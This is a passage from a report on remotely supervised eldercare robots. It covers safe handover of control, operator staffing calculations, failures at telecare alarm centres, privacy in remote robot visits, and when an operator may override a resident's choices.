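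Returning control to the robot's software when the connection is bad could work well for a robot driving down an empty corridor. It is less suitable when the robot has called an operator because its software could not do the task, since control would return to the program that had just failed. In that situation, the software should only put the robot into a safe state and leave the errand until the connection improves.

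The same applies if the connection fails altogether. If the line dropped after an SRS operator had approved an arm movement, the arm might carry on and nobody in the centre could stop it. To prevent this, the robot and the centre could exchange a signal several times a second. If the signal stopped, the robot would put the cup down, hold the handrail rigid or lower the person, depending on the task.

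The safe response can change during a task. An arm reaching into an empty cupboard can stop where it is. An arm that has stopped across the resident's chest may need to withdraw, but only if the sensors show that the way is clear. In a similar case on Mast and colleagues' list of interventions, the arm is touching something and moving the robot might be unsafe, so the operator first asks the resident to remove the objects. If the connection has been lost, she would have to ask by ordinary telephone.

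### Who is in control?

When a connection is restored, the operator may think she still has control when the software has already resumed the task. She may just as easily think the robot is continuing by itself while the software waits for her next command, which delays tasks such as delivering a meal.

On the Örebro robot, a click on the video picture cancelled any journey the robot was making by itself, and a click on the map started a new one. There was no separate button for changing modes. Olatunji and colleagues valued this because participants could switch with little effort, which is useful for someone exploring a flat. In a care service, a stray click could cancel a trip to a resident who had called for help. The operator would need a clear message that the robot had stopped, and preferably a prompt to confirm that she had meant to stop it.

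Handovers can be more confusing when more people can command the robot. In SRS, the resident, a relative and an operator can all do so. Contreras and colleagues distinguish systems by whether the human, the software or both may change the level of autonomy. If both may, control could change hands without anyone asking.

A service could reduce these risks by allowing only one controller at a time, showing everyone who that is, and completing a handover only after the receiving side confirms it. Until then, the robot would stay in its safe state. A stop button should work for everyone, not just the controller, because a relative who sees the robot's arm moving towards her mother's face should not have to request control first.

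### Giving control back

An SRS operator who hands back control early saves time, but the software must account for what she has changed. The design does this well when the operator fits a virtual box around a book. The box gives the software the book's size and the space the gripper may enter, so the software can avoid knocking the book against something on the way back.

An operator's mistakes can also affect the robot after she hands back control. SRS operators can delete false specks from the robot's map and mark soft objects that the arm may touch. If an operator deletes a real obstacle, or marks a cushion as harmless and the resident later leans against it, the software may plan the next movement through that space. By then, the operator may be working on another robot. It would be safer for such changes to expire at the end of the intervention unless somebody has checked them.

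An operator who returns control to the robot may also have to take it back soon afterwards. Of the 12 people in Örebro who took over from autonomous navigation, six went back to it after solving the problem. The other six kept switching between the two methods until they finished. If an operator disconnects immediately, another help request may therefore come a minute later, and it may go to a colleague who has to assess the situation from the beginning. Watching the robot complete its next step would often take less time than a second handover.

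Before leaving, the operator also needs to check whether the robot's errand is still needed. During a long intervention, the resident may have gone to bed or taken the medicine the robot was about to remind her of. If the resident has fallen, the robot should probably not resume its errands while a responder is helping her. It could return to its charger if the way is clear, or stay where it is until the responder says it can move.

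## How many robots can one centre watch and still respond in time?

An operator who stays to watch a robot complete its next step cannot help another robot until that step is done. The number of robots a centre can watch therefore depends on how much operator time each robot needs and how long a resident can safely wait when several robots need help at once.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots that one operator can supervise effectively. The basic estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work while the operator ignores it, and interaction time, which is how long she spends on it when it needs her:

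fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes of help. During those 50 minutes the operator has time to help five others, so she can look after six in all.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave a more general version of the formula, which divides the time a robot stays usefully active after a command by the interaction time. A car needs steering almost whenever it moves, so the two times are nearly equal and the formula gives about one car per driver. The "plus one" in the basic formula assumes that a robot keeps working while the operator deals with it. A care robot that has asked for help has stopped working, so one of the six robots is usually standing still.

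### What happens when people try it

Olsen and Wood tested their formula on simulated robots that searched for targets among trees and rocks. They first estimated neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These estimates were much longer than the time people actually left the robots alone. Users redirected a robot when they saw a dead end coming, or set it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones.

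Interaction time is also less fixed than the formula suggests. Olsen and Wood split it into choosing which robot to help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows. In their experience, giving the command took only a small part of the time, so a better joystick would not raise fan-out much.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people handled. The robot's real ability sets an upper limit on that number, and people fall further below the limit the more they misjudge the robot. An operator who once saw a robot spill soup may keep checking on it, even if its developer's measurements show that it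 can be left alone.

The simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* seem to show the opposite, since the largest team one person could manage was always at least as big as the fan-out estimate. But those robots were surveying an area, where a robot that has to wait loses only some time and an extra one may still add to the ground covered, whereas a care robot that has to wait keeps a resident waiting too. The simulated robots also covered the area much faster when the operator did not simply help them in the order they requested it, which is a more useful result for a care service.

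*Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich) compares predicted and actual results for one user guiding three robots on an exploration task. Research on social robots is closer to care, and *Adjustable Autonomy for Mobile Teleoperation of Personal Service Robots* (Muszynski, Stückler and Behnke) mentions an interface for operating one social robot while monitoring several others in the background. It also cites a finding that direct control works best while the operator is paying attention to the robot, but gets sharply worse as soon as she looks away.

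None of these numbers comes from an eldercare service with a remote centre. The therapist's colleague in Beijing who runs three or four robots at once is in the same building as the robots.

### A centre with 200 robots

Suppose a centre watches 200 robots, each robot sends three help requests a day, and a request takes ten minutes on average to handle. These figures are invented. The request rate is higher than MoveCare's recorded failure rate because these robots are meant to do much more.

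Each robot sends a request every eight hours. It runs alone for 470 minutes and needs help for ten, so the formula gives a fan-out of 48. Dividing 200 robots by 48 gives 4.2, which suggests that five operators are enough, with some time to spare.

Five operators would be enough if the 25 requests an hour were evenly spaced, one every 2.4 minutes, but they are not. If they arrive at random, six or more come in about a quarter of all ten-minute periods, and five operators cannot start on all the requests.

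The Erlang C formula, which telephone companies have long used to staff call centres, estimates the resulting queue. It assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that any operator can take any of them, and that handling times are exponential, which means that most are short and a few are very long. Let c be the number of operators and a the workload, which is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. Here a is 25 × 1/6, or about 4.17, so on average just over four operators are busy. The chance that a request has to wait is

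P = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

The mean wait over all requests, including those that do not wait at all, is P × 10 minutes ÷ (c − a).

| Operators on duty | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Answered within a minute | Time operators are busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 7.4 min | 43% | 83% |
| 6 | 33% | 1.8 min | 73% | 69% |
| 7 | 16% | 34 s | 88% | 60% |
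| 8 | 7% | 11 s | 95% | 52% |
| 9 | 3% | 4 s | 98% | 46% |

Increasing the number of operators from five to seven cuts the mean wait from over seven minutes to about half a minute, but the operators then spend 40% of their time without a request.

A mean wait of 34 seconds is acceptable when a robot can't find a book, but when someone is lying on the floor, the 12% of requests that wait more than a minute matter more. If the centre answered emergencies first, about 8% of them would still wait over a minute with seven operators, because an operator would have to finish a routine job. Letting operators interrupt routine jobs would work better. This is safe if the robot is standing in a corridor, but less so if its gripper is beside someone's face. Either rule works only if the robot recognizes that a request is an emergency.

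### A quiet night and a bad update

Fewer requests will arrive at night, because most people are asleep. If only five an hour arrive during an eight-hour night, the rate for the rest of the day has to rise to 35 an hour to keep the same daily total. Five operators could not keep up with that rate, and with seven the mean wait would be 4.8 minutes instead of 34 seconds.

With two operators at night, a quarter of the requests would wait, and 22% would wait for more than a minute, even though each operator would be busy only 42% of the time. Answering 98% of requests within a minute would take four operators, each busy for about 13 minutes an hour.

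Long interventions are a particular problem when so few operators are on duty. If one of two night operators keeps a fallen woman company for 40 minutes until a responder arrives, three more requests will probably come in and take up most of the other operator's time. If someone else fell then, there could easily be no operator free.

A faulty software update is worse because it makes robots fail together. Suppose an update damages the maps of half the robots, and 100 of them request help within a few minutes, creating almost 17 hours of work. Nine operators also handling the usual requests would need about three and a half hours to clear the backlog, and seven would need about six. Two night operators would still have more than 40 of the 100 requests left after eight hours.

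Hiring enough staff for a day when a faulty update sets off 100 nearly identical requests makes no sense. It is cheaper to install each update on a few robots first, never install one just before the night shift, and let a technician reverse it on all the robots at once. Until the faulty update is reversed, staff would have to find the emergencies among the requests.

### How fast alarm centres answer

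Emergency-alarm services, the nearest analogy to robot oversight, have faced the same staffing problem for decades, and British ones publish some of their results.

TEC Quality's *TEC Monitoring*, a standard for certified British alarm centres, sets a benchmark of answering 97.5% of alarm calls within 60 seconds and 99% within 180 seconds. Calls that a machine answers do not count. The hypothetical robot centre would need nine operators to meet both targets, or one for every 22 robots, whereas the fan-out formula allows one for every 48. It could manage with fewer operators if only urgent requests had to meet the standard and operators could interrupt everything else to handle them.

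Some services meet TEC Quality's response-time targets. Gateshead Council's *Our Telecare Services Association (TSA) membership* reports that its service answered 97.6% of calls within a minute and 99.9% within three minutes between January 2022 and January 2023. These are the council's own figures, and they depend on what counts as a call. Camden Council in London, which has the same targets, says that services may leave out background alarms such as inactivity monitors. A robot's automatic alert that a resident has not moved all morning would be similar, so a robot service that used the same rule could leave some of its most important alerts out of its figures.

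Camden's rules also require at least two fully capable operators in the control centre at all times, unless the centre works jointly with another. This keeps the service open if one operator falls ill, but the night example shows that two may be too few when each request takes ten minutes.

Waits can be very long when a service is badly short of staff. A woman in East Sussex pressed her alarm and got no answer for nearly 45 minutes, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *East Sussex County Council (22 005 836)* (2022). The council's investigation found neglect. The provider later took on 33 more staff, and response times improved.

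### Calls that staff answered and misjudged

Response-time figures measure only the time until someone answers the call. Coroners' reports show what can happen after that. A coroner in England or Wales who finds a continuing danger to life must report it to whoever could reduce it. These reports describe individual calls in detail, but because they cover only deaths, they cannot show how often alarm centres make mistakes.

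Bourke (2022), in *Reginald Cauthery Prevention of future deaths report*, describes a fire in London in February 2022. A frail man of 82 pressed his pendant at about 21:38, and the centre answered at 21:41. The call handler then spent several minutes asking him and a relative whether his smoke alarm was really sounding, and did not ring 999 until 21:47. Firefighters had already arrived at 21:43, because a neighbour had called them. The man died of his burns the next day. A response-time chart might just have counted this call as answered within three minutes, but it would not have shown the six minutes between that answer and the handler's 999 call.

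His smoke alarm was not connected to the telecare system. Bourke writes that if it had been, the call would have had priority and the handler would not have needed to confirm it. A similar gap existed in Croydon a month earlier, when a couple in their seventies died in a house fire. *Caroline and Bernard Cleall Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (Collett, 2025) records that Mrs Cleall pressed her pendant but was too far from the main unit to make herself understood. The operator did not hear the smoke alarm and sent the service's own responders, who called the fire brigade only after they found the fire.

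At 02:20 on 2 March 2024, a man of 64 with an open ankle fracture pulled his emergency cord. He had Huntington's disease, a brain disorder that had slurred his speech and altered his response to pain. According to *Mr YZ* (Godfrey, 2025), his first words were unintelligible, and then he indicated that he was all right. The operator logged the call as accidental, and the man bled to death before 08:00. Godfrey found that the operator had followed his protocol and the industry's guidelines, which makes the case troubling for a service that relies on procedures. She thought more time or more specific questions might have revealed what was wrong. The company later changed its protocols.

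A robot's camera might have shown the operator the blood, and in the fires, a robot in the room could have picked up the sound of the smoke alarm. This is probably the best argument for putting a robot at the other end of an alarm call. But having the robot ask the resident first has a weakness, since this man would have told it that he was fine.

More careful questioning takes time, so staffing has to allow for it. In the invented centre, two extra minutes per request would raise the workload to exactly five operators' worth, and a team of five would fall steadily behind. A manager who judges operators mainly by how quickly they pick up the next call also gives them a reason to cut the current one short. TEC Quality partly guards against this by requiring managers to review at least two calls a month for every handler. A complaint about the Gateshead service, whose response times look so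 good, shows why these reviews are needed. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Gateshead Metropolitan Borough Council (22 000 026)*, a man's daughter said that an operator could not hear him properly, ended the call and took no further action.

### Getting someone to the door

Even when an operator makes the right decision, help may not arrive quickly. Gateshead aims for 90% of its mobile responders to arrive within 45 minutes. In Newham, east London, an alarm service kept a man on hold for over ten minutes while it spoke to the ambulance service, and the crew then found his key safe empty. The man died. According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Newham (24 006 066)* (2024), only a coroner could decide whether the delays contributed to his death.

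Sometimes no emergency service agrees to visit. Devonish (2026), in *Lesley Higginson*, describes a 72-year-old woman in Cheshire whose remote welfare service could not reach her one Saturday in January 2026. The service asked a neighbour to check, without success, and then rang the emergency services. The police declined to attend. The ambulance service first accepted, then refused because nobody could confirm that she was at home. The neighbour then reported seeing her out that day, and the welfare service closed the case. Firefighters forced the door the next day and found her dead. A robot in her home might have shown the ambulance service whether she was there.

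### When the alarm never arrives

A centre's response times leave out calls that do not get through. On 25 January 2026, a person with a memory disorder died in a Finnish care home after pressing a safety bracelet 11 times in an hour. MTV Uutiset's *Otkes tutkii* reports that both phones meant to receive the alarms were switched off. The company that runs the home blamed staff for not following its instructions on phones and equipment, according to Demokraatti's *Järkyttävä kuolemantapaus Attendon hoivakodissa* (2026). Finland's safety investigators are looking into the death.

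Anoush Summers, a 77-year-old woman in London, had a wrist alarm that was reported broken on 6 January 2024, but nobody repaired or replaced it. She fell on 11 January or that night, lay there until a carer came at nine the next morning, and died of hypothermia two days later. Buckett (2024), in *Anoush Summers*, found that the last carer to see her before the fall had not read the notes and did not know the alarm was broken.

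Britain's change from analogue to digital phone lines has cut people off from their alarm centres. Older alarms send a tone down the analogue network (Centre for Care, *On hold*, 2025), which phone companies are now withdrawing. About 1.8 million UK households use telecare, according to Which?'s *Closing the Gaps*.

On 1 December 2025 the communications regulator, Ofcom (2025), fined Virgin Media £23.8 million for the way it handled telecare customers between August 2022 and December 2023. The company had failed to identify many of them properly and, although it knew the risks, had disconnected telecare customers who did not respond to its messages about the change. Their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while the line was off. Ofcom says this put thousands of people at direct risk of harm. Without a 30% discount for admitting its failings and settling, Ofcom would have fined the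 company £34 million.

Ofcom also mentions 42,991 telecare customers, but that is the number Virgin Media has since contacted to help them through the change. Neither Ofcom nor Virgin Media has given an exact number of people affected, according to the BBC's *Virgin Media fined £24m for leaving vulnerable customers 'at risk of harm'*.

The change is still under way. Openreach, which runs most of the old network, must switch it off by 31 January 2027, while Virgin Media O2 and KCOM have until later that year, according to UA.News' *UK minister urges protection for vulnerable landline users*. The industry body TSA (2026) warned in July that alarm calls over the remaining analogue lines were failing more often and that a significant number of analogue devices were still in use. The Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* surveyed 63 councils that provide telecare and found that only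 16 had replaced all their analogue alarms.

Care robots will mostly use broadband from the start, so they avoid the problem of old equipment, but a power cut can still disconnect them. The copper network carried its own electricity, whereas a home router stops working when the mains power fails unless it has a battery. Phone companies have to provide only one hour of backup, according to the Digital Poverty Alliance's *DPA backs calls to delay digital landline switchover to 2030*. A robot has its own battery and could carry a mobile connection, but a storm that cuts the power may also disable the phone mast.

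If 40 robots lost their connection, they could look the same on an operator's screen as robots that need no help. TEC Quality requires centres to identify alarms that have failed to connect, have deadlines for contacting the person, and make someone responsible for doing so. A robot centre would need the same rule and enough staff to ring 40 homes in one evening.

The centre can also fail. In a presentation for TSA, Sadler proposes that a critical service should never go more than an hour without being able to answer life-threatening calls. Meeting that limit requires a second site or a partner centre that can take over the calls.

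### Does oversight save labour?

Van Osch and colleagues, who developed the Dutch robot ROSE, reasoned that older people need attention several times a day but for no more than two hours in total, so one operator could serve several homes and carers would become five times as productive. They say that their tests confirmed the gain, but the tests they published used one robot in one flat. Five residents may need only ten hours of help a day between them, but they are likely to need some of it at the same time, such as at lunch.

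In the invented centre, each of the 200 robots needs 30 minutes of an operator's attention per day. Nine operators are on duty around the clock, which adds up to 216 hours a day, or about 65 minutes per robot. For more than half of that time, operators are on standby. By this rough estimate, a robot has to save more than an hour of paid care per resident each day before oversight saves any labour, even without counting technicians and responders.

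The size of the centre makes a large difference. The table shows how many operators a centre would need to meet TEC Quality's benchmark with the same three requests a day.

| Robots | Operators on duty | Robots per operator | Operator time per robot per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 3 h 36 min |
| 200 | 9 | 22 | 65 min |
| 2,000 | 53 | 38 | 38 min |

In a large group of robots, random peaks and lulls in demand partly cancel out, so the centre needs less spare capacity per robot. A new company with 20 robots would probably lose money on every one, so it will be tempted to promise a slower response or to grow quickly. If it grows, a failed server or a bad update will affect more homes at once.

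When better software reduces requests for help, staffing falls by a smaller proportion. If the 200 robots asked for help half as often, the centre would still need six of its nine operators, because requests would still arrive at random. Each operator would be busy only about a third of the time. As robots improve, a larger share of the cost of oversight pays for time spent waiting, and operators get less practice at handling requests.

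Local responders also have to be on standby. Stevenage Borough Council's support officers attended 1,127 calls in the year to March 2025, about three a day, and 148 of them were for falls (*Specialist Support Services Performance*). The council runs the service day and night to cover these visits. A robot might make some of them unnecessary, for example by letting an operator see that the resident is unhurt, but it cannot replace a person who helps someone up from the floor.

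Alarm centres already use some of their quiet time for medication reminders and welfare calls, which TEC Quality's standard covers. Operators of care robots could do the same if they can break off when an alarm comes in. An existing alarm centre is therefore a more promising place to run a small robot service than a new, separate centre, since it already pays night staff. It would still need more staff, because an operator guiding a robot's arm is not free to answer a pendant alarm.

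Counting hours also ignores differences between an operator's work and a carer's. An operator can work sitting down, in a town where staff are easier to find, and without driving between clients. A care provider that cannot recruit enough home carers might reasonably use an hour of an operator's time to save an hour of a carer's. This would ease the shortage of carers but not reduce the total amount of paid work.

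## Who may enter the home through the robot, and whose decision prevails?

An operator in another town can use a robot to look round a resident's kitchen without being let in at the door. For example, the American company 1X sells remote visits as part of its household humanoid, NEO, and has rules about when they may happen.

1X does not sell NEO specifically for eldercare. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes a machine that folds laundry and tidies shelves, for $20,000 or $499 a month. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that 1X eventually wants NEO to help elderly parents and disabled people, and admits it is still working on such uses.

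### How a NEO session works

NEO works alone by default. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot through a chore it can't do alone. The owner can also steer the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone and a virtual-reality headset.

*Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes sessions in which a remote operator connects to the NEO robot. The operator works in the United States and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about the eye level of a standing adult. Even when a session is booked, the owner must admit her by voice or by phone when it starts. While she is connected, the rings of light where NEO's ears would be change colour.

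1X also promises to blur people in the operator's picture. The Jerusalem Post describes blurred figures, while SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions only faces. The owner can also mark zones where the robot may not go. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and that NEO will not clean a forbidden bathroom because it cannot enter on its own either. These protections are company promises reported by journalists, not findings from people's homes.

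An operator may look at pictures from the robot to do a chore, and the company may also use them to train its software, which is a separate thing for the owner to agree to. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, treats privacy as a sliding scale on which NEO can work better the more data its owner gives up. According to the company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, owners can opt out of the training. The day before the launch, 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covered website visits and orders but did not mention pictures from the robot. The terms of sale, which customers see only when they buy, may mention them.

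Training pictures from home robots have leaked before. In 2020, according to SMARTmania, test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum photographed their testers' homes, and temporary workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures. Some of the workers shared pictures in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to the data collection, but almost certainly not to having such pictures shared on social media.

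### What 1X had delivered by late 2026

In October 2025 The Wall Street Journal tested 1X's NEO robot for a day at the company's headquarters. According to SlashGear and DroneXL (2025), the robot completed no tasks on its own because a person in a headset controlled everything. SMARTmania describes an early press test, probably the same one, in which NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, even with a human in control.

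That test is a year old, and 1X has changed the software since. In January 2026 it presented a new AI model with videos of NEO ironing a shirt and watering plants, although the model needed 12 seconds of computing to plan five seconds of movement. Company videos are weak evidence of what a robot can do in an unfamiliar home. In February, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reported that NEO still needed help. In July, *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) reported that NEO's impressive hands still lacked reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

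1X (2026) announced on 30 April that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production. The robots were going to the company's laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", which according to SMARTmania meant employees' homes. 1X planned to ship the first robots to customers later in 2026. It also said that in five days it had sold its first year's production of over 10,000 robots, but these were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit. No established news outlet appears to have confirmed a delivery to a paying customer. So nobody outside the company has yet shown how its rules on remote visits work in a customer's home, let alone the home of someone with dementia.

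### When a daughter buys the robot

Suppose a daughter orders a NEO for her mother, who has dementia and lives alone. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the person placing the order, allow only personal, domestic use, and do not mention anyone else in the home. They also forbid customers to distribute the robot to a third party, and it is unclear whether a mother in her own flat counts as one.

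The daughter has the app, so she books the sessions, draws the forbidden zones and sets the sliding scale. Owner approval therefore protects her, even though the robot films her mother. She could also put on a headset and steer the robot around her mother's flat. In SRS, the operator avoided this problem by calling the resident first. A service could follow that rule and keep the app's convenience if the daughter could book a session but only her mother could admit the operator.

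NEO's protections suit chores much better than emergencies, because nobody can schedule a fall and an unconscious woman cannot admit an operator. Blurring might hide bleeding or a seizure, which the call-centre staff in the SRS interviews wanted a camera to see. The bathroom is an obvious room to put off limits, but people fall there. An eldercare version would need an emergency exception to each of these rules. The exception should be narrow, such as a detected fall followed by no answer, because a vague one ("if there are concerns") would let an operator in on most days.

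### Agreeing once or agreeing every time

A resident who signs a consent form when the robot arrives cannot foresee what an operator will see months later. But if operators asked her permission every time, at the invented centre's rate of three help requests a day, she would have to answer about 1,100 requests a year. She would soon be saying yes without listening.

It seems better to ask residents once about small, predictable visits and every time about any others. A resident might give standing permission for an operator to identify things on the kitchen shelves for up to two minutes, without recording. Entering the bedroom, a visit by a relative, or any use of the pictures for training would require separate permission each time. Someone should also review the standing permission with her every few months, because people change their minds about functions they chose themselves.

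Both methods are harder to use with a woman with dementia, because her capacity (her ability to understand, weigh and express a choice) may vary with the time of day and the question. She may follow a question in the morning that confuses her at dusk. She may be unable to weigh up a year of data sharing but still be sure that she doesn't want a stranger in her bedroom now. A single note in her file that she "has capacity" or "lacks capacity" is therefore little use to an operator.

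The operator can ask the resident a short question about the present, such as "May I look at the kitchen table to find your glasses?", and check that the answer fits. A yes that doesn't fit the question is not consent, and the service then needs a decision from someone who knows her. A no should end a routine visit even if she can't explain it, because wrongly accepting a no does less harm than wrongly accepting a yes. In this example, the glasses stay lost for an hour.

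There is little research on this. AboJabel and Abo-Rass's study of family carers, discussed below, excluded people caring for someone with dementia because of the special ethical difficulties. *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It draws partly on a study of 20 telepresence robots in five Canadian care homes between 2021 and 2024. The study included 18 residents with dementia, all still able to communicate in English or Chinese, 17 relatives, and 20 staff and managers.

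Relatives could start a video call and drive the robot without help from staff or the resident. This greatly helps residents who can no longer manage a phone. One daughter visited every day, speaking Cantonese with her mother and leading her through simple exercises. When another resident wanted to share the sunset, her daughter drove the robot to the window and they watched it together. But if a resident does not have to answer a call, she also has no natural moment to refuse it. A robot could wait at the door, announce the caller, and turn back if the resident waved it away.

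### People who never agreed

A home-care worker, a neighbour or a grandchild may come into the camera's view without having agreed to be seen. Hung and colleagues describe a relative who called while a staff member was caring for a resident. The staff member made sure that the call respected the resident's privacy, and the relative watched and afterwards thanked the staff. One worker found such thanks meaningful and motivating.

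That is encouraging, but the relative was grateful and the care home had agreed to the study. A care worker might feel differently if a critical son watched every visit from his office. A care provider can ask its staff for consent in advance and tell them when relatives may call. For other visitors, a sensible default would be that an operator connects while they are in the room only if they agree or there is an emergency.

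The coloured rings on NEO's ears are not enough to tell visitors that a remote operator is watching. A plumber who has never heard of 1X won't know what the colour means, and 1X also uses the rings to show battery charge and attention. A spoken announcement would work better, such as "This is Anna at the support centre. I can see the kitchen."

BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* relays a common defence of remote operators, that people already give up privacy when they let in a housekeeper or an electrician. This is a fair answer to the claim that no stranger should ever look into a home. But a resident can see that an electrician is there, watch what he looks at and see him leave. She can't do the same with an operator working through a robot unless the service gives her a way to.

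### Is anyone there?

The residents in Canada could see which relative was calling, but a humanoid looks the same whether software or a stranger is controlling it. A resident who thinks it is software may undress in front of it or tell it things about her family that she would never tell a 1X employee.

The resident may also make the opposite mistake and believe, after a few friendly sessions, that someone is always watching. If she falls, she may lie on the floor waiting for Anna, the operator, who disconnected an hour ago. This mistake seems more dangerous, and a signal that appears only when an operator arrives does little to prevent it. The operator should also announce when she is leaving and explain how to call her back. If the resident forgets announcements within minutes, the operator may have to repeat them several times in one session, and should behave as if the resident did not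 know anyone was there.

Residents can grow fond of a robot even when they know there are people behind it. When the Canadian study ended, one resident told the researchers, "I have a friend and he left. I liked seeing people through him." Another did not mind, because he was used to the phone beside his bed. Hung and colleagues treat removing a robot as an ethical problem in itself. A service should therefore tell residents at the start how long it will last, and leave them another way to reach the same people.

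### What people accept

Hung and colleagues summarize the trial of the tabletop robot Misty, in which the older people had few ethical concerns, their relatives worried about privacy and data security, and the professional carers feared that robots would reduce human contact. A service that consults only the family would therefore hear about privacy and data security but might never learn what the resident objects to.

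Families do not always want the robot either. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (AboJabel and Abo-Rass, 2025) reports interviews with 20 Muslim adults who were caring for a parent. Each read a story about three children who use a robot to help look after their widowed mother. All opposed using a robot for their own relatives. Some of their reasons, such as malfunctions and loneliness, were familiar from other countries, but they also felt a moral duty to provide the care themselves. The interviews lasted about 20 minutes and concerned an imaginary robot. Nobody asked the parents, who might have preferred a robot to their own children for some tasks.

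In the American part of Hung and colleagues' research, 33 older people, carers and service providers watched a demonstration of Labrador, a robot that delivers items around the home. They could imagine it bringing water or medicine, but thought people should continue to do the bathing, dressing and lifting. They completed a five-to-ten-minute survey straight after the demonstration, so their answers reflect first impressions.

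Most of this research is about robots or visits from relatives. Much less of it is about a paid stranger looking through the robot's cameras, which the older people in the SRS interviews accepted only as a last option. MoveCare's residents stayed willing to live with faulty robots while technicians explained the faults, but those technicians did not watch the residents through a camera.

### She has fallen and refuses help

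Suppose the woman who fell in her hallway at three in the morning tells the operator that she is fine and wants to be left alone. The operator first has to find out what she is refusing, which may be the ambulance, the neighbour with the key, or a stranger seeing her in her nightdress. If she objects only to being seen, the operator can turn the camera away and keep talking.

There is a good case for respecting her refusal. She is the one who will spend the night in a hospital corridor, or have to argue with a daughter who now wants her in a care home. An adult who understands her situation has the right to make a choice that others think unwise, even after a fall. Overriding her could also make her less safe in the long run. If calling for help means losing control of what happens next, she may not call next time, or may switch the robot off.

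The argument for overriding a refusal of help after a fall is that the fall may have impaired the person's judgment. A head injury or a stroke can leave someone confused but sure that nothing is wrong, and a remote operator cannot examine them. The man with Huntington's disease who bled to death in 2024 had indicated that he was all right. An unnecessary visit causes half an hour's annoyance, but failing to send help when it is needed may be fatal.

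These positions differ less than they seem to, because a remote operator cannot take anyone to hospital. She can usually only keep watching and send someone, whom the resident can still turn away in person. If the resident's refusal is unclear, sending the neighbour overrides very little, but having the robot unlock the door would override much more. Jang and colleagues claim that NEO can open doors for guests from its first day. If a robot lets in a responder after the resident has said no, it takes away the resident's last means of refusing. Opening the door therefore needs stronger grounds than sending someone, such as visible bleeding or answers that no longer make sense.

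If the woman seems clear-headed, the operator can ask whether she hit her head, whether she can move both legs, and how she plans to get up. The operator can then agree to check again in ten minutes. If the woman is still on the floor at that point, her plan has failed and the operator has a new reason to send someone.

The resident could also settle the matter in advance. She might decide while well that someone should come if she has been on the floor for 20 minutes, whatever she says then. Philosophers call an instruction to ignore one's own later objections a Ulysses contract, after the hero who ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast. But people change their minds, and her daughter may have talked her into giving the instruction. It is more trustworthy if it names a plain fact, like the 20 minutes, and if she can cancel it on any ordinary day.

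### The daughter wants the camera on

Suppose a daughter lives three hours away, pays for her mother's robot and wants to be able to look in at any time, and her mother says no. The daughter's fear is reasonable, since alarms fail and people who fall don't always press them. But her mother would have to dress in front of the camera, and paying for the robot doesn't entitle the daughter to watch her. If the mother understands the choice, her decision should prevail.

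Accepting a camera will not always feel like a free choice to someone who needs the robot to bring her meals and cannot have it otherwise. A robot that drives around needs its camera, but it can use the picture without showing it to anyone, so "off" could mean only that nobody can watch. SMARTmania reports that even when NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to the company's servers, supposedly without the company storing it. The mother might accept a camera that others can see through only if she has fallen and does not answer. A door sensor like those in Hefei, with an alert after a few hours instead of 24, might give the daughter much of the reassurance she wants.

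If dementia prevents the mother from weighing the choice, the decision still isn't her daughter's alone. How the mother lived before matters, for instance whether she kept her curtains drawn, and so does how she behaves now. If she hangs a tea towel over the robot's head every afternoon, she is objecting, even if she can't say why. A specific danger can outweigh that objection. If she has twice walked out in the night, there is a strong case for a camera on the hall between midnight and six, but no case for one in the bedroom at noon.

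### The operator wants to stop the robot

In the last example, the robot is bringing a resident the whisky she asked for at eleven in the morning, and the operator thinks it shouldn't. If she could walk to the cupboard, nobody would stop her. If the operator halts the robot, she loses a choice that other adults have, only because she depends on a machine for it. Unless the whisky is dangerous with her medicines, the operator should let the robot bring it.

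Suppose the resident asks for her evening tablets, but the operator's notes show that she took them an hour ago. A carer in the room would not hand her a second dose, and the operator should not let the robot do so. The operator can pause the robot while it is still at the cupboard, where stopping is safe, and tell the resident what the notes show. The notes may be wrong, or the resident may have dropped the first dose. If they can't agree, a pharmacist or nurse can decide, and for most tablets a short wait does little harm.

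The cases differ in how serious and immediate the danger is, and in whether the resident knows about it. The operator's disapproval should not affect the decision. Operators will not always follow this rule, particularly if they expect to be blamed for a bad outcome but not for disrupting the resident's morning.

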